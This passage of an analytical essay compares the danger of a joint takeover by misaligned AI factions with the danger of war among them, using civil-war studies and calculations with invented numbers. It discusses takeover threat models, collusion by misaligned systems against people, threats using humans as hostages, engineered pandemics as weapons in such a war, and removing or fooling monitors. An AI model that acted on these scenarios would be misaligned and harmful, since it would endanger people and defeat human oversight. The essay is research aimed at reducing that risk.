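Members of an ethnic group share a language or an ancestry but can want very different things. Fearon and Laitin note that rebels often threaten and punish members of their own group to keep them from talking to the government. They classified 58 of the wars, about half, as ethnic and 20 as mixed or unclear. In the other 36, the fighters had not mobilised along ethnic lines, so a country's ethnic make-up can't explain much about those wars. Goal-blocs are divided by their goals, so differences between them might predict conflict better than differences between ethnic groups do.

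The measured effects are also modest. In the study by Esteban and colleagues, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of polarization raised a country's chance of conflict in a five-year period from about 13% to 29%. The same move in fractionalization raised it from 12% to 25%. Even a highly polarized country would therefore probably stay at peace over those five years. For wars that kill at least 1,000 people in a year, the chance rose from under 3% to just under 10% with polarization, and from about 3% to 6% with fractionalization.

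All of these studies count people and do not measure power. A minority that commands the army may be as strong as a majority that doesn't. The problem is worse with AI systems, because one of two factions could have 80% of all copies while each had half the computing power. RQ would then be 0.64 if we counted copies and 1.00 if we counted computing power. Neither figure would include other sources of strength, such as access to weapons or to the systems that run a power grid.

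The data also cover only conflicts with a government on one side, and Fearon and Laitin's clearest results concern the strength of that government. A country among the poorest tenth had an 18% chance of a civil war starting within a decade, compared with 11% for a country with the median income and 1% for one among the richest tenth. They think income matters mostly because richer states have better police, armies and administration. The odds of a war starting were also about five times higher in a state's first two years of independence.

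If Fearon and Laitin are right, the number and size of AI factions may matter less than whether some authority can find and stop those that turn to force. They point out that even a few hundred rebels can keep a war going if the state can't find them. A small AI faction might do the same if it could hide its copies, and its share of the population would then be a poor measure of the danger it posed.

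## What conflict among AI factions would do to people

Differences in goals protect people from a joint takeover only at the risk of war, so it matters which would be worse. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

More than half of that extinction risk comes from the systems' factories and power plants, which could make Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. But keeping people alive would probably slow the systems' growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very slight concern for people could therefore lead the systems to spare them, and Redwood Research puts the chance of some such motive at about 85%. One commenter put it at no more than 10–15%,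 which would make extinction the likely outcome. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* predicts either few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back instead of waiting for industry to kill them.

### Resources for the war effort

AI systems that care slightly about people would spare them only if doing so required little sacrifice, and rivalry can make the sacrifice large. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he called conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster barely increases the total that all the systems can obtain, but it can give one of them a much larger share.

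Suppose two equal factions each double their industry every month and will divide everything beyond Earth in proportion to their size. If one pauses its growth for a month to keep Earth habitable, its share falls from a half to a third. A faction willing to give up a billionth of its resources to save people may not be willing to give up a third of its resources. If both paused together, their shares would stay the same and they would give up almost nothing to save people, but each would have to trust the other to pause.

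A race for resources among AI factions could end in human extinction if the factions already control most land, energy and industry, can't enforce an agreement, and race for long enough that a month's delay matters. Nate Soares, who wrote the essay, doubts that the race would last, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If people still control most of the economy, a faction that diverts electricity or farmland could cause shortages, but people could recover.

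Current models don't reliably protect even resources they need themselves. Hammond and colleagues describe a test in which groups of agents managed a fishing lake, a pasture and industrial pollution. The most advanced of the 15 language models tested avoided collapse in only 54% of cases.

### Weapons that do not spare bystanders

Bengio and colleagues point out that until robots become as skilful and numerous as people, a rogue AI would depend on human industry for electricity and hardware. In a war between factions, the people who run one side's power stations would be targets for the other. Once robots can do the work, factions no longer have this reason to kill the other side's workers or to protect their own.

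A virus is an especially dangerous weapon in such a war because it kills people and leaves computers unharmed. Bengio and colleagues imagine an AI that secretly prepares a lethal, highly contagious virus. Even with the help of friendly superintelligent systems, people might need months or years to run clinical trials and manufacture a vaccine, and the attacker could release more viruses in the meantime. If infections start from one case and double every four days, there are about 33 million after 100 days and a billion after 120.

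Having more factions makes such an attack more likely, because it takes only one that would gain from mass death. If each of ten factions independently had a 5% chance of being one that would gain, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them would. Several engineered pandemics could cause extinction, while a single one that left governments and industry working would be a disaster people could recover from.

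### Automated retaliation

A faction that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack may let software strike back without waiting for a person's approval. Suppose each of two sides has one false alarm every 1,000 days. Over ten years they will have about seven between them, so if retaliation is automatic, war is almost certain. If people check every alarm and catch 99% of the false ones, the chance of war falls to about 7%.

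Hammond and colleagues warn that unreliable or conflict-prone AI in military command could escalate a conflict quickly and by accident. They also note that reliable systems could avoid needless escalation better than people do, because such systems can take in more information, consider more outcomes and judge their own uncertainty more accurately. In the example, software that caught 99.9% of false alarms would be safer than the human checkers.

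The damage would depend mostly on which weapons were used. Automated cyberattacks might cause blackouts that engineers can repair, while nuclear weapons could kill a large part of humanity. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* calls nuclear war the best case if AI systems badly mishandled a standoff like the Cold War, since later weapons could be far worse. Even AI systems that faithfully served two rival governments could start such a war, so it does not require misalignment.

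### Threats against what others value

People can also become hostages if at least one faction cares about them. In Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a simple example shows when a threat pays. Applied to hostages, faction A doesn't care about people, faction B does, and A threatens to harm them unless B hands over some resources. If B gives in, A gains 5 and B loses 5. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, A loses 2 and B loses 10. If *x* is the chance that B gives in, A gains from making the threat when

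5*x* − 2(1 − *x*) > 0

which means that *x* is above 2/7, or about 29%. If B gives in 30% of the time, A still gains on average, although it has to harm people in the other 70% of cases.

Clifton notes that B should not believe a one-off threat from a rational A, because once B has refused, carrying out the threat would only leave A worse off. The threat becomes believable if A has committed in advance to carrying it out, as in a commitment race. If B could prove that it would never give in, A would have no reason to make the threat. B could also adopt a surrogate goal, so that A threatens something harmless instead of people.

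Threats are the main reason researchers worry about outcomes worse than extinction. An AI that is indifferent to people gains nothing by making them suffer, but it might do so to carry out a threat. Redwood Research thinks such threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death, though it considers it unlikely that AIs would have motives for deliberately harming people. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Clifton's agenda, suspects that threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of future suffering.

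Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers how threats could affect the value of the whole future. In its example, Alice doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, the outcome is probably worse by his values than if Alice had never existed.

Doing harm may also take fewer resources than doing an equal amount of good. If a unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, then spending 1% of all resources on carrying out threats cancels the good done with the other 99%. Even if nobody carries out a threat, those who care most about others could lose most of their resources to extortion. Forethought says it has not studied the subject closely. Researchers publish little about threats because discussing them could make them more common.

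If no AI faction cares about people, the factions have no reason to use them as hostages against one another, although a faction could still threaten people directly to make them surrender something. A faction that cares about people would defend them, but its enemies could then threaten people to coerce it.

### A winner who rules alone

A war can end with one faction in control of everything. If that faction is misaligned, people lose control as permanently as they would in a joint takeover, and they also suffer the damage of the war.

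War among the factions may be worse for people than a peaceful division of the world. Suppose one of five equally powerful blocs cares slightly about people and the others don't care at all. In a peaceful division, that bloc gets a fifth of everything, which is far more than the billionth needed to keep people alive. If the five fight until one has everything, there is only a 20% chance that the winner cares about people.

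Forethought gives a more ambitious example of what a division could achieve. One group could turn the Milky Way into the kind of good society most people imagine, while a smaller group that wants as much happiness as possible takes the other galaxies. Each would get almost everything it wanted. But Forethought warns that when only a few hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right values.

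Clifton points out that conflict becomes less likely once one actor has achieved dominance. If one AI faction won decisively and cared slightly about people, it could again spare them, because it would no longer be racing anyone.

### What people could gain from rivalry

Factions may compete for human support. Suppose two factions each have 45% of all power and people have the remaining 10%. Neither can win without people, so each has a reason to offer them good terms. If the split is 70, 20 and 10 instead, the strongest faction can ignore people. People's support is therefore worth most when the factions are evenly matched and still need human workers, laws or infrastructure.

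A faction could also win support without offering most people anything. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI that gives a dictator technological or political advantages in return for his help, or that influences elections through social media. This kind of competition would benefit a few rulers, and a faction would probably manipulate people if that took fewer resources than paying them.

Rivals can also expose each other's preparations. Clifton notes that a country that watches another carefully is likely to discover if the other is building a doomsday device. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, member states let one another fly over their territory to observe military activities. AI factions might detect signs that human inspectors would miss. Exposure protects people only if they believe the accusation and can still act on it. Being watched can also encourage commitment races, because a commitment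 puts pressure on a rival only if the rival can see it.

If no faction can defeat the rest, people may be able to live under a balance of power. AI Impacts includes the objection that rivalry might do harm without threatening humanity's survival, since no rivalry is known to have had so bad a result, and that advanced AI might even improve matters. Past rivalries are only limited grounds for reassurance, though, because no earlier rivals could fight with weapons they had designed to be harmless to themselves. It is also unclear which distribution of power is safest. Clifton notes that scholars of international relations disagree on this, though one dominant power seems preferable at first sight.

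Small peoples caught between great powers have had mixed results. In the nineteenth century, Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent as a buffer between British and French colonies, but it had to give up territory to both. Poland also had powerful rivals for neighbours, but Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to divide it, and by 1795 no Polish state was left. In eastern North America, Native nations bargained with both the French and the British until Britain won the contest in 1763. By then British commanders had cut back the gifts that had helped to maintain their alliances, and several nations went to war against the British that year.

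Rivalry between great powers protected these peoples only until the powers made a deal at their expense or one of them won. People living among AI factions would face both dangers, and would have less to offer the factions once robots could replace them.

### Who is fighting

The danger to people also depends on what the warring factions want. If all of them are misaligned, none has a reason to limit harm to people for its own sake, and much depends on when the war breaks out. If it starts while people still control the data centres and power supply, it may reveal the danger and weaken the factions enough for people to shut them down. If it starts after people have lost control, they remain powerless whichever faction wins, and the race for resources may kill people whom a single ruler would have spared.

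Wars between systems that each serve a human side are more like past wars. Both sides want at least some people to survive, and the winner answers to people. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would kill a fifth as many people as the average takeover in Redwood Research's estimate. It would also probably leave people in charge, although a side with much stronger AI might make its rule over the losers permanent. But such a war could still cause extinction, even if the systems served their sides faithfully. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that in the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments would probably have preferred complete surrender to the nuclear war they came close to. Clifton suggests that failures of cooperation may be particularly harmful when threats are involved and the parties represent human values.

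If a faction that serves people fights a misaligned one, it has more to protect. The misaligned faction needs only its computers, its power supply and the means to repair them, while the other also has to keep billions of people fed, healthy and safe from viruses. The faction that serves people may have to leave useful weapons unused and give in to threats that its enemy could ignore, so it would have worse chances even with equal computing power. Such a war could be deadlier than one between two human sides, but people would keep control of their future if the faction that serves them won.

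## Which mix of similarity and difference leaves least danger

Few writers have directly compared the danger of a joint takeover with that of war among AI factions, and their conclusions depend heavily on how they expect AI systems of similar strength to treat each other.

### Existing attempts to weigh the two risks

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a future shaped by one superintelligence with a future shaped by many in *The polarity problem*, a draft posted on the EA Forum. If each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned with people, a single superintelligence would probably be misaligned, but about 10% of a large population would be aligned, so people could count on having some advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the large population. They add that people might still have influence as part of a coalition, as small states sometimes do.

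Aligned systems hold a tenth of all power on average whether there is one system with a 10% chance of being aligned or a large population in which a tenth of the systems are aligned. The guaranteed tenth is much better for people's survival, because sparing people takes few resources, but only if the aligned systems can keep it. Suppose there are ten equal blocs, each with an independent 90% chance of being misaligned. Misaligned blocs then hold more than half of the power 99.8% of the time. If they always agree to shut out the rest, people lose control more often than they would with a single system, which is misaligned 90% of the time. A large population makes the average outcome more certain, which helps people only if the average system is good enough or an aligned minority can keep its share.

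Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that people could become casualties of a long war among AI systems. They accept that if such wars are likely enough, gambling once on a single system might be safer.

Their models assume that AI systems can't avoid conflict by bargaining, because the weaker one can't trust the stronger one's promises. Under this assumption, a system that doesn't know whether it is ahead is less likely to attack. If AI systems can bargain, uncertainty about relative strength can instead make war more likely, as it does in Fearon's account of war.

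Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect differences in design to protect against a single winner, because a leader has to plan a separate attack on each kind of rival. In the earlier example, the leader could strike after 0.6 months, and the defence would be ready after 1.0. If the leader faced several such rivals and their different designs added half a month to its preparations, it could not strike until 1.1 months, after the defence was ready. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also note that a single alignment method is less likely to work on systems with many different designs.

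*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a speculative blog post, argues that having several AI systems would let developers learn from one system's mistakes, whereas they would have to align a single dominant AI correctly the first time. According to the post, the alignment researchers of 2015 probably could not have aligned GPT-4 without having seen it or its predecessors. The post also warns, as Hendrycks does, that competition favours systems that don't care about people. Even without that pressure, the systems' values may drift as they learn from one another, and almost any random change would take them further from human values.

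According to the same post, defences that stop a misaligned AI from attacking people also stop an aligned AI from disabling its misaligned rivals. They therefore make a mixed population more likely, whether or not that is safer.

#### How many different values

Forethought has tried to estimate the best number of value systems, although its model concerns powerful people, not AI systems. It divides these people into four types. "Bodhisattvas" want to use distant galaxies for the best possible purposes, "rivals" want the same galaxies for something else, "easygoers" care little about them, and "destroyers" ruin everything if they can. If there are no destroyers, the value of the future in the model is the bodhisattvas' share of all bodhisattvas and rivals.

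Suppose 1 in 10,000 people is a bodhisattva, 1 in 10,000 is a rival and 1 in a million is a destroyer. With *N* powerful people, the expected value, as a fraction of the best possible, is about

½ × (1 − 0.9998<sup>*N*</sup>) × 0.999999<sup>*N*</sup>

The result is 1% for 100 people, 43% for 10,000, 45% for 100,000 and 18% for a million. Adding people at first mainly raises the chance of including a bodhisattva, but once the group almost certainly has one, adding more mainly raises the risk of including a destroyer.

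Taking other benefits of diversity into account, Forethought estimates that the best number of people is between 10,000 and a million. It warns that the estimate is very sensitive to guesses, and it considers it somewhat unlikely that one person could destroy so much. It also assumes that the people differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen humans do. Ten thousand copies of one AI model would be far less varied.

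*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that the dangers of dividing power among many AI projects are hard to weigh against those of concentrating it in one. Dividing power risks the spread of dangerous technology, repeated takeover attempts and failures to cooperate. Concentrating it risks permanent control by one set of values, a single point of failure, and an attack by rivals before the project can dominate them. The paper also argues that one organisation would test its AI less thoroughly than many would, which would make it easier for the AI to deceive people.

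### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show which assumptions matter. Suppose *n* equally powerful blocs each have a 0.2 chance of being misaligned, independently of the others. A takeover requires misaligned blocs with more than half of the power to agree on a plan. A lone misaligned bloc needs no agreement, and each additional one halves the chance of agreement, so *k* misaligned blocs agree with probability 0.5<sup>*k* − 1</sup>.

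In this model, war does half as much harm to people as a takeover, and its probability is 0.5 times an index of how divided the AI population is. The index is either polarization, which is highest for two equal blocs, or fractionalization, which keeps rising as blocs are added. The total danger is the chance of a takeover plus half the chance of war.

With three blocs, a takeover needs at least two misaligned ones. The chance of exactly two is

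3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096

and they reach a deal half the time, which contributes 0.048. The chance that all three are misaligned is 0.2³ = 0.008, and they reach a deal a quarter of the time, which contributes 0.002. The chance of a takeover is therefore 0.05.

Three equal blocs have a polarization of 0.89, which gives a chance of war of about 0.44. War counts half, so it adds 0.22 and brings the total danger to 0.27. If the chance of war is instead based on their fractionalization of 0.67, it is about 0.33, which adds 0.17 and brings the total to 0.22.

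| Blocs | Danger from takeover | Danger from war (polarization) | Total (polarization) | Danger from war (fractionalization) | Total (fractionalization) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Among these populations, ten blocs are safest if polarization drives war. If fractionalization does, ten are the most dangerous and two are safest. Both indices have some support in the civil war data, and choosing one over the other is enough to reverse the answer.

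Three blocs are more exposed to a takeover than two, because any two misaligned blocs out of three form a majority, whereas with only two blocs, both have to be misaligned.

#### A less likely war

If war is one-fifth as likely, every mixed population in the table is safer than a single bloc on both indices. The highest total for a mixed population is 0.09, for three blocs with polarization, compared with 0.20 for one bloc. The results would be the same if war were one-fifth as harmful instead.

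The comparison also depends on how well developers align each bloc. Let *m* be the chance that a bloc is misaligned, and return to the original chance of war. One bloc has a danger of *m*. Two blocs, with fractionalization as the index, have a danger of

0.5*m*² + 0.125

Two blocs are safer than one only when *m* is above about 0.13. If AI systems are likely to be misaligned, it makes sense to accept some risk of war for the protection that rivals provide. As alignment improves, rivals provide less protection for the same risk of war.

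#### Blocs that fail together

The chance of a takeover falls so quickly in the first table because the blocs become misaligned independently and misaligned blocs often fail to reach a deal. The next table shows the danger from takeover alone when each assumption is removed in turn.

| Blocs | Both assumptions hold | Misaligned blocs always reach a deal | All blocs are misaligned together or not at all | Neither assumption holds |
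|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.20 |

Either assumption is enough to make a takeover less likely than with one bloc. If both fail, the chance of a takeover is 0.20 however many blocs there are, and differences in goals only add the danger of war. Hubinger and Ruthenis together would predict this case, in which the systems all turn out misaligned and can strike deals.

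There is some evidence that AI systems from different developers share weaknesses. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that prompts that defeat one model's safeguards often work on others. It suggests that designers might deliberately encourage varied objectives among AI agents so that they don't all fail at once. But a shared weakness to hostile prompts doesn't prove that models would also acquire misaligned goals together.

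#### How many blocs it takes

The calculation assumes that misaligned blocs need a majority of the power to do the most harm. *resilience via fragmented power*, a post on the EA Forum, shares the idea behind this assumption, arguing that even a malevolent AI is no problem if it has little power. The post concludes that the aim should be to keep any one system from having much.

The virus attack that Bengio and colleagues imagine would need only one rogue system. If a single misaligned bloc is enough for a disaster as bad as a takeover, the danger is

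1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>

This gives a risk of 0.20 for one bloc, 0.36 for two, 0.67 for five and 0.89 for ten, before counting the risk of any other war. The case for many small blocs would therefore fail if a small faction could use a weapon to kill most people.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about war. It conjectures, without proving it, that if even one advanced AI expects to gain from a takeover, the only stable outcome involves some conflict, because one aggressor can draw in systems that would have preferred peace. But police restrain violent people without the whole population going to war, so the conjecture probably holds only if the aggressor is strong relative to everyone else.

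#### When many blocs become two

The number of blocs may also change after the start. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* predicts that weaker AI systems will join forces against whichever is ahead, because a leader that can beat each rival separately may lose to several at once. The post bases this partly on multiplayer strategy games such as Civilization, where it says players often form two evenly matched coalitions that fight until the game ends.

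If ten blocs formed two such coalitions, polarization would rise from 0.36 to 1. Total danger on that index would rise from 0.09 to 0.25, which is worse than with a single bloc. On the other index, total danger would fall from 0.23 to 0.13. The prediction is weak evidence about AI systems, since players of these games usually win by beating everyone else. AI systems could gain more from dividing resources than from a stalemate, as the post points out.

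#### When both dangers rise together

The risk of a joint takeover and the risk of war can grow together in a race between states. They trade off in the calculation because it varies only the number of blocs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a contest between the United States and China to build AI that surpasses humans would make war more likely and also encourage both to neglect safety. Each side would struggle to judge the other's strength, because AI can't be counted like missiles, and might fear that it was about to fall behind.

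If haste raises each bloc's chance of being misaligned from 0.2 to 0.3, then with three blocs the chance of a takeover doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, not counting any increase in the chance of war. Reducing the pressure to race could lower both risks without changing how similar the AI systems are.

### Mixes that a count of blocs leaves out

AI systems can be similar in some ways and different in others, so counting blocs misses some of the most promising combinations. The three below illustrate the range, and the changes in their numbers are again invented. For comparison, when the calculation uses fractionalization as the index, total danger is 0.21 for five ordinary blocs and 0.20 for one bloc.

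#### Different goals, compatible bargaining rules

Torges thinks developers could build separate AI systems that agree on how to bargain, although he tends to prefer one joint system. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests a related approach in which AI agents read one another's code before making a deal, much as in DiGiovanni's conditional commitments.

Suppose five blocs with compatible rules are four times less likely to fight. Because the rules also help conspirators, each additional misaligned bloc lowers the chance of a deal against people by only a tenth instead of a half. The danger from war falls from 0.20 to 0.05, while the danger from takeover rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The total falls by about half, to 0.10. If all five blocs are misaligned together, they reach a deal about two-thirds of the time, and the total is 0.18, barely below that of a single bloc.

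*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends regularly adding new agents, retiring others and shuffling groups, so that no group has time to form a cartel. That would also keep rival blocs from building the record of honest dealing that helps them stay at peace. Compatible rules are therefore most useful if people can see the deals and block those made at their expense.

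Systems that share a rule also need a continuing reason to follow it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that shared standards can fix miscoordination but not conflict or collusion. A bloc that has agreed to an equal split may well have a reason to take more, so it needs to expect that it will lose something by cheating. Capable systems might help by monitoring agreements or mediating, but Hammond and colleagues warn that they could also create harder problems. Adults, for example, can stop children from fighting and still fight other adults.

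#### Different loyalties, shared respect for people

AI systems could serve different companies or governments and still all refuse to kill people or take away their control. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a blog post, comes close to recommending this. It proposes designing superintelligent AI to be humble, cautious and multilateral. Such an AI would presumably avoid irreversible steps that others oppose.

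A shared but weak concern for people can do more in a mixed population than in a single bloc. Forethought explains this with a model of goods that everyone values a little. Suppose there are ten blocs, and each values a unit of resources spent on people's welfare 0.15 times as much as a unit spent on its own goal. No bloc would spend anything on people by itself, since it would give up 1 to gain 0.15. But if all ten agree to spend one unit each, every bloc gives up 1 and gains 10 × 0.15 = 1.5. In general, the deal is worthwhile when the number of blocs is more than 1 divided by the weight each gives to people. A single bloc with the same weak concern would have nobody to make the deal with and would spend everything on its own goal.

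The blocs must be able to hold one another to such a deal, and they must all value some of the same things. If one bloc cares about people's survival and another about preserving the planet without people, they have no shared goal to contribute to.

Suppose that shared respect for people lowers each bloc's chance of misalignment from 0.2 to 0.05 and halves the damage of war, because both sides spare cities and power stations. In the calculation with five blocs, a takeover then almost never happens, and the danger from war is 0.10. Nearly all of the remaining danger comes from war, because respect for people does little to prevent war between systems that serve rival governments.

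Giving every system the same respect for people probably means training them in similar ways, which makes them more likely to fail together. Suppose the training has a 0.05 chance of failing in all the blocs at once, and that misaligned blocs then always reach a deal. The takeover risk rises to 0.05 and the total to 0.15, which is still below 0.20. Sharing one good safeguard can therefore be safer than having several poor ones, even though the safeguards no longer fail independently. The respect might not last, however, because competition could wear it away, as Hendrycks describes.

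#### One bloc with internal checks

The remaining option is a single goal-bloc with checks built into it. The bloc has no rival to fight, so the danger depends on whether the checks can catch a misaligned system. Catching half of all such cases lowers the danger from 0.20 to 0.10, and catching nine in ten lowers it to 0.02. If the monitor shares the bloc's goal, it catches nothing and the danger stays at 0.20.

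Bengio and colleagues propose a monitor that has no goals, and so no reason to join a plot. Their "Scientist AI" would learn to explain observations and estimate probabilities without trying to change anything in the world. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an AI agent's proposed action breaks a safety rule under any plausible reading of the rule, and block the action if that chance is too high. The proposal works only if developers can keep such a system from acquiring goals as it becomes more capable, and if nobody switches the guardrail off.

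Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the second problem for a project run by people. Its best guess, described as very uncertain, is that merging all Western efforts to build human-level AI into one would do more harm than good. A single project could adopt checks and balances as policy, but a very powerful one could drop them. Competing projects have to attract customers to survive, and their staff have the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct at rival projects. The paper's main concern is that a few people could seize power. The 0.20 in the calculation leaves this danger out, because an aligned bloc might serve those people faithfully.

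The objection to internal checks also applies to an AI bloc that could rewrite its own checks. Rival blocs are harder to remove, which is their main advantage as a check, but they also make war possible.

| Mix | Who favours it | What it assumes | Danger if it works | Danger if it fails in the way described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five blocs with different goals and compatible bargaining rules | *Multipolar AI is Underrated*; Torges, as the more practical of his two options | Blocs keep to the rules, and people can block deals made at their expense | 0.10 | 0.18 |
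| Five blocs with different loyalties and shared respect for people | *Humble Superintelligence*, in part | The training works, and competition doesn't wear the respect away | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| One bloc with internal checks | Torges leans towards one joint system; Bengio and colleagues propose a suitable check | The monitor doesn't share the bloc's goal, and nobody can remove it | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The three mixes come out equal when they work, but only because of the numbers chosen for them. They also differ in what people could do after a failure. If there is only one bloc and its checks fail, there may be no second attempt. If one of five blocs loses its respect for people, the other four can still oppose it, as long as the same fault hasn't already spread to them and one bloc can't do irreparable damage alone.

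Some of the safeguards can be combined. A guardrail without goals could watch five blocs as easily as one, and check their deals with each other as well as their actions. Blocs that respect people could also adopt compatible bargaining rules, which would prevent some of the wars that respect alone doesn't. But the more training, rules and monitors the blocs share, the more damage a single hidden flaw can do.
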